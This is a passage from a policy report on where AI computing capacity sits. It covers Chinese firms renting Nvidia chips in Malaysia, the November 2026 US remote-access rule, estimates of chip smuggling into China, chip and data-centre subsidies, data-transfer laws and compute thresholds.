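National totals count chips where they are installed, but the user may be in another country. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. Chips can also leave the country named on their export papers and end up in China, which makes the totals themselves wrong.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider from Singapore, appears in accounts of both chip use from abroad and chip smuggling. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba. The chips were in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and at least six parties had some control over them. American and Singaporean authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

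| Party | Role | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, China | Reported user | Train or run models, and copy the results home |
| Speedmatrix, Malaysia | Operator of the chips | End the customer's access |
| YTL, Malaysia | Owner of the data centre | End the lease |
| Malaysian government | Authority over the site | Visit it, or refuse a permit to re-export the chips |
| Nvidia, United States | Supplier | Refuse to sell more chips |
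| US government | Authority over American technology abroad | Require licences or blacklist companies |

Renting adds the user's nationality to the factors already involved, which are the data centre's location and the nationalities of its owner and chip supplier. Everyone in the table except Alibaba could interrupt or discourage the work in some way without moving any chips. But they had to act while the work was still going on, because switching off the chips in Johor doesn't recover a trained model that the customer has already copied to China.

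### Renting chips in South-East Asia

Until November 2026, American law mostly did not restrict this kind of renting. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to January 2009, when BIS advised that export regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, advice it repeated in 2014. On this reading, nobody has exported the chip, because it stays where it is and the customer receives the results of a calculation.

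Whether a licence was needed therefore depended on who acquired the hardware. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed one to receive an H100. A Malaysian company generally didn't, and it could then rent the chip to the same Chinese company, subject to sanctions lists and limits on military uses. In its new rule, BIS makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", so companies that relied on the old position may still face disputes about it.

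Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The best available figure for Malaysia is an estimate by people in the industry that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia doesn't require operators to disclose their customers. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services the partners offer.

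By the earlier figure for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, each chip needs at least 1.25 kilowatts, so half of 1.4 gigawatts, or 700 megawatts, could power at most 560,000 H100s. Newer chips with the same ratio of computing to power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 would raise that maximum to about 830,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be well below either figure, because much of this capacity runs online shops, social media and ordinary cloud services, and some of the power goes to cooling. But even a tenth of 560,000 would be 56,000 H100s, more than two-thirds of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

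The evidence is firmer for one provider. Nvidia found servers with about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If those processors were on average at least as powerful as an H100, Megaspeed alone had more AI capacity than Horinger. The figure doesn't show how many of the processors Chinese customers used.

A renter doesn't need an electricity connection, a building or spare parts, but it owns nothing when the contract ends. This may suit a developer that needs a large cluster for three months, though a country that relied on renting would have no chips of its own if its suppliers withdrew.

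### The US rule of November 2026

BIS says it wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that he had never seen anyone other than BIS write a BIS rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

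BIS still doesn't treat renting out computing as an export in itself, but it regulates the chips used to provide it. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, and the rule applies wherever the data centre is.

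"Significant" means above the threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s at 15,830 TPP each. A cluster of that size draws about a megawatt. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 system has about 40,000 TPP, so 300 are enough, or just over four of the 72-processor racks described earlier.

BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by counting one connected system as several small ones. Matching Horinger would take more than a hundred unconnected sites at the threshold, and chips spread that thinly would be of little use for training a large model.

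A change of customer can also trigger the rule. If a data centre received its chips lawfully and later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. This is the largest change from the earlier rules, under which American control over use mostly ended once a permitted buyer had the chips. The requirement applies even if the chips are in a server made outside the United States.

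Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security officials will review applications case by case, and operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chips because the United States can't easily take back those already in Johor. It is still serious for a cloud company, which would fall behind its competitors within a year or two if it couldn't buy newer hardware, but much less so for an operator that planned to close soon.

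Over the 90 days, a customer renting 10,000 H100s can also get more computing from them than a cluster at the threshold would deliver in three years.

A separate licence requirement covers chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. It applies whoever the final customer is. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but the exemption covers only this requirement. The data-centre requirement would still apply to an American cloud company that used its chips in Johor to supply Alibaba above the threshold.

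The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS thinks these don't pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, and an exporter can't tell from the hardware which of the two a customer is running. Officials will have to rely on contracts, the operator's records and checks of who owns the customer. A device that reported a chip's location, which some lawmakers want, wouldn't help, because the customer could run a language model without moving the chip.

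BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting of companies among the possible consequences. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The loophole had been BIS's own published position for seventeen years, so the companies that used it had reason to think they were acting legally.

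### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, software agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft applies when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when people abroad use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already made public is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

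The United States now restricts some remote use of its chips, while China would not restrict remote use of its models. If a Chinese developer wanted to serve Malaysian customers by running a restricted model on rented Nvidia chips in Johor, it might need Beijing's approval for the model, and the company renting out the chips might need an American licence. The developer could serve the same customers from Inner Mongolia without either.

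### Malaysia after the rule

In 2021 data centres made up 0.4 percent of the investment Malaysia approved, or RM1.25 billion. In the first half of 2026 they made up 43.9 percent, or RM95.8 billion. By the end of September the total for data centres and cloud computing had reached RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). If the two totals cover the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, so the slowdown began before the American rule. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns.

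Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at 23.5 gigawatts. That is about seventeen times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity that people in the industry describe, so it presumably includes a lot of approved capacity that nobody has built.

The effects on finance started before the rule was published. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to estimate how much of its income came from Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for new data centres and expected delays of up to six months. One said demand still exceeded supply, but without chips "you can't even offer any compute". The same banker thought no lender would lend to a company once the United States had begun to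 investigate it.

The Malaysian government changed its position quickly. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, Johari told operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

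On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they were involved in diverting chips. Three of them, including Speedmatrix, are listed in Malaysia. The same day, Malaysian authorities advised data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

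This fits poorly with the view that host countries gain the power. Malaysia has legal authority over the buildings and electricity, and its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, yet it followed an American blacklist within a day. Its operators need new American chips, and the United States had threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerated evasion, which could hurt Malaysian exporters with no connection to AI. American companies were also Malaysia's largest source of foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, against RM38 billion from China. Malaysia may also simply have wanted to stop smuggling. It has required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025.

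### What an empty data hall is worth

A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one unnamed person's guess, but it fits the bankers' account of stalled deals. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, saw investors becoming more selective rather than leaving.

How much an owner loses after building a data hall depends on who else can use it. Suppose a Malaysian company has built a 100-megawatt hall for a Chinese AI developer. At American prices, the hall would cost about $1.4 billion. The developer can't get a licence, so the hall stands empty, and the owner collects no rent but still has to pay interest on its loans.

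An American cloud company could fill the hall without a licence for Malaysia. If it had chips ready and nowhere to put them, the hall would save it the $1.4 billion cost of a new one and perhaps two years of building. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay to a site of this size costs about $550 million, so the hall could be worth up to $2.5 billion to the company. The owner would probably get less, because the figures come from American sites, the buyer may have other halls available, and a building designed for older servers might need a new cooling system. Still, the building can be worth almost nothing or more than it cost, depending on who has permission to bring in the chips.

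American companies could probably use the space if every Chinese customer left. Those customers are thought to use 700 megawatts, only 2 to 4 percent of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that American AI data centres may need by late 2027. Malaysia's share of world capacity might then hardly change, and a count of chips by country would not show that the chips there had passed from Chinese to American users.

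Some data centre owners with Chinese customers don't have to find new ones, because they also host shopping sites and social media, and the exemption for recommender systems protects some of that work. Even these owners may have trouble expanding, though, because a Malaysian operator still needs a licence for new chips. Owners who built only for AI developers are most at risk of losing their customers.

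Power contracts are harder to value. The former project manager said some operators signed for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, half of it meant for Chinese customers, to lock in the price. They thought the profit from cheap power could exceed the penalty for not using it. That calculation works if another tenant arrives soon. If none does, the operator pays for electricity, or the right to it, but has no computers to run on it. An operator that hasn't started building may do better to pay the penalty and stop, since it can still avoid the cost of the hall.

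### How many chips reached China illegally

Smuggled chips are harder to count than rented ones, whose locations are known, so researchers have to rely on indictments and news reports. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so capacity rented abroad is additional.

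Epoch AI makes the estimate in two ways, one starting from the chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other from the chips on sale inside China. A smuggled chip normally has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The count of diverted chips begins with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, but prosecutors appear to believe that most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

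The other large case involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them. The missing 50,000 were probably mostly newer Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. This gap between import records and inventory doesn't prove smuggling, since the chips could be in storage or in a third country. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had sent chips out of Malaysia. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips reached China.

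Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated reports and for undiscovered cases. It runs thousands of simulations with different values for each uncertain number, but a simple version of the calculation shows what affects the result most. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

| Case | Alleged (H100-equivalents) | Assumed to have reached China |
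|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | 192,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the total to 154,000. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, which would make the true figure about 610,000. The figure would be about 190,000 if they have found 80 percent, and about 1.5 million if they have found 10 percent. These figures are close to Epoch AI's own results for this method, a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, and the evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on studies which find that about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud come to light.

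The estimate from sales inside China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have banned chips. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a typical seller sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

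Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the one based on diverted chips. The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the higher estimate because both methods allow for a small chance of very large totals, which pulls the averages up. Averaging also narrows the range. The narrower range is reasonable only to the extent that the two methods make different errors, and both rely heavily on reporting by the same few newspapers.

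Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from their figure to estimate smuggling through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
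| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips through 2025 than ChinaTalk does, but 47 percent more computing power, because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. The agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its 2024 figures for sellers and their sales from the CNAS study, so all three estimates share some of the same guesses.

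Smuggling matters much more to China's computing capacity than to the world's. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is only about 3 percent of world capacity, roughly what xAI had at the time. But China had bought legally or produced only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would make up 19 percent of China's total, including them, at the bottom of the range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the top. At the median, smugglers had supplied about as much computing power as Huawei is likely to produce in nine months of 2026.

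A large total doesn't necessarily mean large clusters. Many of the sellers that reporters interviewed handled dozens of chips a month, and one described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. Shipments this small suit universities and small companies better than a laboratory that wants to train a frontier model. But either of the two big alleged cases could have filled a cluster of tens of thousands of chips if most of the hardware went to one buyer.

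The November rule could increase smuggling if Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips try to buy them illegally. The closest precedent is the American ban on the H20 between April and July 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months. But the chip in greatest demand was the B200, which Chinese companies could not legally buy even before the ban. The B200 had only recently become widely available, so smuggling might have grown just as much without the H20 ban.

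If some customers do switch to smuggled chips, the United States will have less control over the chips they use. It can press a data center operator in Johor to cut off a customer, and the operator will probably agree because it wants more chips. It has no such leverage over someone running a server in Shenzhen, where reselling a smuggled chip isn't illegal.

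## Whether subsidies and regulation change where capacity is built

Export controls limit where companies may send chips. Governments also try to influence where companies build, through tax breaks, grants, data laws and bans on construction. A small incentive may determine which of two similar sites a company picks for a new project, but a company needs a much bigger reason to leave a site it already runs.

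### What a delay, a tax break or a tariff is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran their model of a 100-megawatt data centre for ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, the model combines the cost of construction and equipment with electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and time to power. It averages two cases, one in which the owner generates power on site until the grid connection arrives and one in which the owner waits for the grid.

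The model assumes that each of the site's Nvidia GB200 processors initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. Rents fall as newer chips appear, and the owner buys a new set every four years over a twelve-year horizon. The model adds eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation to estimate the site's value after year twelve. It discounts everything at about 6 percent a year after inflation. Under these assumptions, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion.

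The last column of the table converts each loss into months of delay, at $550 million a year.

| Change to the American site | Value lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million | 12 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 10 months |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million | 7 months |
| Moderate server tariffs (20 percent, with buyers bearing 60 percent of the cost) | $172 million | 4 months |
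| On-site turbines double in price | $168 million | 4 months |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million | 1 month |

The cost of delay depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At a 6 percent rate, pushing all later costs and income back by a year lowers their present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 percent, close to the model's figure of 5.5 percent. A company that pays 10 percent for its capital would lose about 9 percent. These estimates leave out what a developer might gain by training a better AI model before its competitors, so they probably understate the cost of delay for such developers.

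The UAE ranks first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The ranking is sensitive to build times. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less, but would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less.

The ranking depends even more on the assumption that a data centre earns the same everywhere. Raising revenue by 5 percent raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a revenue difference of 2 percent would cancel the UAE's lead. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices in January 2026, prices in most of the countries were within 10 percent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. If that lasted, a South Korean site would be worth nearly 40 percent more than in the model, which would probably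 move South Korea from among the slowest countries to first place in the ranking. Those prices are for answering users' requests. The assumption of equal revenue is safer for training AI models, because customers can compare prices worldwide.

The model also calculates in whole years, so small differences in its results are unreliable. For example, an extra month of delay can raise a site's value if it pushes a chip purchase into the next year.

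Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten queues rather than offer subsidies. That is good advice for a country like Germany, where building takes eighteen months longer than in the United States, because a subsidy would have to be worth more than $800 million for every 100 megawatts to make up for the delay. But a tax break worth $338 million could easily decide which of two American states with similar build times gets a project, unless the other state offers the same. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed thirty studies of American state and local incentives in 2018 and concluded that they change the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive them.

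### Grants for chip factories

The US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025. The act bars companies that accept grants from materially expanding advanced production in China for ten years.

| Company | Grant | Investment it supports | Announcement of main new site | Result there |
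|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | About $90 billion in four states | Ohio, January 2022 | No production until 2030 or 2031 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | Arizona, May 2020 | First fab producing since late 2024 |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | About $50 billion by 2030 | New York, October 2022 | First output around 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | Texas, November 2021 | Missed its 2024 start date |

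The grants cover 9 to 13 percent of the investment, and the tax credit is worth more. For one of TSMC's $22 billion fabs, the original credit could be worth $5.5 billion, and a third of the grant would add $2.2 billion. Together they would pay for about 35 percent of the fab. If plant and equipment make up half the cost of a finished wafer, that would lower the wafer's cost by about 17 percent. A wafer that would have cost 25 percent more than a Taiwanese one would then cost about 3 percent more. The subsidy is therefore large enough to change a decision based on cost.

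Three of the four companies announced their main new site before Congress passed the Act, but this doesn't show that they would have built without it. The Senate had already approved $52 billion for the chip industry in June 2021, and Intel postponed its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio in 2022 while the bill was stalled in Congress.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the most likely to have been built without the CHIPS Act, since the company announced it before the bill was introduced, although it expected some federal support. TSMC raised its planned investment from $12 billion to $40 billion four months after the Act passed. In March 2025 it raised the total again, from $65 billion to $165 billion, without a new grant. By then its American customers were asking for local production and the president was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The Act therefore probably had some influence on the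 second and third fabs and less on the later ones.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied for the CHIPS Act, estimated in 2024 that the United States would have 14 percent of world chipmaking capacity in 2032, compared with 8 percent without the Act. The association has reason to make the difference look large, but even six percentage points is a modest shift for a decade of effort.

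The EU Chips Act, which came into force in September 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. Most of the aid comes from national governments. Germany offered Intel almost €10 billion towards two fabs in Magdeburg that would have cost €30 billion, but Intel cancelled them in July 2025. In Dresden, a joint venture led by TSMC is building a fab for more than €10 billion, about half of it German aid. It will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, using processes several generations too old for leading AI processors. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission forecast a share of 11.7 percent in 2030, up from 9.8 percent in 2022.

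Subsidies seem to influence where a company builds a fab that it already has reason to build, and to do little for a fab that lacks customers. Intel had generous subsidy offers from the United States and Germany but, unlike TSMC, too few outside customers, and neither Ohio nor Magdeburg has a working Intel fab.

### Europe's AI Gigafactories

The EU has a separate programme for AI data centres. In February 2025, the European Commission announced its InvestAI fund and a plan for "AI Gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. That June, the Commission planned to open the official call for bids in the last quarter of 2025. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, opened it on 30 July 2026, seven to ten months late, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

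| Step | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | Last quarter of 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Bids due, second lot | 12 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Bids due, first lot | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Choice of winners | Early 2027 | No new date |
| Start of operations | Within 18 months of selection | No new date |

The first lot was delayed because some member states hadn't finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites were due to open in mid-2028. If the twelve-week extension delays the opening by the same amount, the first lot's sites would open in autumn 2028, more than three and a half years after the announcement.

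The EU's AI gigafactory plan has grown from five sites to as many as seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in all. The Abilene site in Texas has about 400,000. If 600,000 chips were each as powerful as the processors in Nvidia's GB200 systems, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, roughly what SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has. Chips bought in 2028 will be faster, but other countries will be buying them too.

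Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public money reaches the EU's AI gigafactories as orders for computing time. The EU commits in advance to buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match that amount. The companies have to finance construction themselves. The headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from a site on its territory, according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

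At Epoch AI's US prices, the computing hardware for 100 megawatts costs about $3 billion, so the EU's maximum order would be about $510 million. A one-year delay costs a site of that size about the same amount. The owner has to supply computing time in return for the order, so it is worth less than a grant of the same size. A company that could have started building in late 2025 may therefore lose more by waiting for the programme than it gains from the EU's order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise expect the programme to steer capital into projects that take far longer than commercial ones.

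It isn't clear how much of this capacity would have been built anyway. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one group's proposal to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, though the group has yet to choose the Swedish site. Two of its members, Nscale and Verda, already run AI cloud businesses and might have built some of this capacity without the tender. The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies become the main early customers, and exempts the services they sell from some of the sovereignty conditions. Europe could end up with new data halls that mostly serve the American companies it wants to depend on less.

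### Laws that keep data at home

Governments can also create demand for local data centres by making it harder to process personal data abroad. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tests whether companies respond by building more local data centres.

The study used a commercial property database to count the net number of data centres that opened each year in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. It rated each country's privacy law from 0, for no rules on sending data abroad, to 6, where a regulator has to approve every transfer. A language model classified the laws, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all twenty in a random sample. By 2024, 71 countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is at level 4.

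The study compares the change in openings after these countries tightened their laws with the change over the same years in countries that had not tightened theirs, or did so only later. This measures the effect of the laws only if openings in both groups would have followed parallel trends without them. The trends were close to parallel before the laws, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

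| Group of countries | Extra sites a year | Standard error | Increase over earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.97 | 21 percent |
| Industries closer to consumers | 1.33 | 0.66 | 33 percent |
| Industries further from consumers | 0.08 | 0.29 | 3 percent |
| Higher GDP | 1.05 | 0.58 | 22 percent |
| Lower GDP | 0.01 | 0.04 | Too few sites to measure |

For all countries together, the estimated effect of the laws is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect is clearest in countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers and so presumably handle more personal data. Kässi and Lehdonvirta calculate that these countries would have had about 22 percent fewer data centre sites by 2024 without the laws.

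Several checks suggest that the laws caused the increase. Cryptocurrency mining sites, which benefit from cheap power and investment incentives but hold little personal data, didn't become more common after the laws. Stricter laws had larger estimated effects. Openings in neighbouring countries didn't fall, so the new sites don't seem to have been diverted from them.

Privacy laws can increase local building even if they reduce total computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta show this with a simple model in which the law sets a minimum local share. In an invented example, a company uses 100 units of computing, 20 at home and 80 abroad, and home units cost 20 percent more. A new law raises the minimum home share from 20 to 40 percent, which raises the average price by about 4 percent. If the company cuts its use by roughly 2 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, its total falls to 93 units.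 Its use of local data centres still rises from 20 units to 37, while its use of foreign ones falls from 80 to 56.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears in the first table. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested six subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely. After they corrected for this, neither the consumer result nor the high-GDP result was significant in the main data (p = 0.18 and 0.32). Both were significant when they capped extreme values. But capping gives less weight to the years in which a country opened the most data centres, and those years matter a great deal for where computing capacity is located.

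The results for electrical capacity are also hard to believe. In the consumer-oriented countries, tightening the law is followed by an extra 79 megawatts a year, compared with an earlier average of 17. Divided by the 1.33 extra sites, that is about 59 megawatts per site, roughly fourteen times the earlier average per site. The capacity figures come from a different database, which records a site's latest known size and not its size when it opened, so some of the increase may reflect later expansion.

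Classifying the laws also involves judgement, and a country's classification can change a lot between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Kässi and Lehdonvirta put the United States at level 3 and counted 63 countries with strict laws. By April, they had moved it to level 0 and counted 71. The American change doesn't affect the main estimates, since both levels are below the threshold.

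The study's biggest limitation for AI is that it doesn't distinguish AI data centres from others. It also looks for displaced projects only within the same region, on the grounds that a data centre has to be near its users. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay caused by distance hardly matters for most AI use in 2026. A country could therefore attract ordinary data centres with a privacy law while its companies train and run their AI models on another continent.

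### Where projects go after a local ban

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that American developers have mostly avoided local opposition by choosing friendlier states, often building far from large cities. They warn that this is getting harder as more states, cities and counties consider bans.

Two cases from August 2025 show that a developer whose plan fails in one city may move only a short distance, or not at all. Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer kept the land, which lies in the surrounding county, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. In Missouri, the developer CRG withdrew a proposal in St. Charles, which then banned new data centres for a year. CRG then pursued a large data centre in Festus, about 40 miles away.

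These cases can't show how often blocked projects reappear nearby. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked American projects and $46 billion of delayed ones by March 2025. Its count doesn't record where the developers built next, or whether they would have built there even if the first project had gone ahead.

Singapore gives a better idea of what happens when a ban covers a whole country. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and cautiously resumed in 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in the world. But much of Malaysia's boom came after Singapore lifted its ban, and cheap land, available power and Chinese demand for rented chips would have attracted some of the investment anyway. Singapore's existing data centres, with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity,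 stayed where they were.

Developers facing a county or state ban can still build elsewhere in the United States, so only a national ban would force them abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think is unlikely to pass. In their model, a ban that delayed American projects for a year would make four other countries more attractive, though none of them has enough spare electricity for everything the United States would have built.

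### New investment and existing plant

No policy in these cases moved a working fab or AI data centre to another country. TSMC has kept expanding in Taiwan while it builds in Arizona. The data-flow study finds more openings in countries with strict laws and no matching losses in neighbouring countries. Local bans usually stop new permits but do not affect sites that are already running.

The amounts in the Carnegie model help explain this. Losing state tax breaks or paying double for electricity could change a developer's choice between two proposed sites. But the owner of a data center that is already running would accept either expense, because it would be much less than the $1.4 billion cost of a replacement hall.

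A permanent cost could still lead the owner to move abroad when the chips need replacing. A 30 percent tax on servers, for example, would add about $900 million to the cost of each new set of chips, so avoiding the tax on two sets would more than cover the cost of a hall abroad. The owner could build that hall while the old one was still earning money, and send the next chips there.

Because so much of the world's AI computing power is new each year, a government can change a lot by influencing only new projects. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a country that attracted an extra tenth of new installations would gain about 6 percentage points of the world total in a year. If the stock grew by only 20 percent and owners retired nothing, the same extra tenth would add less than 2 points.

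## What compute thresholds, verification and treaties assume about location

Subsidies, bans and data laws affect where companies build, while other policies concern what developers do with the hardware once it is running. Laws with compute thresholds apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A bill before the US Congress would require a way to check where exported chips are, and draft treaties would cap AI training worldwide. All of these work only if officials know how much computing power a developer has and where it is, or can find out in time to act.

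### Whether a fixed amount of computation marks a dangerous model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names two notable compute thresholds, one in the EU's AI Act and one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. EU law presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Biden's order required reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number that September in SB 53, its law on frontier developers.

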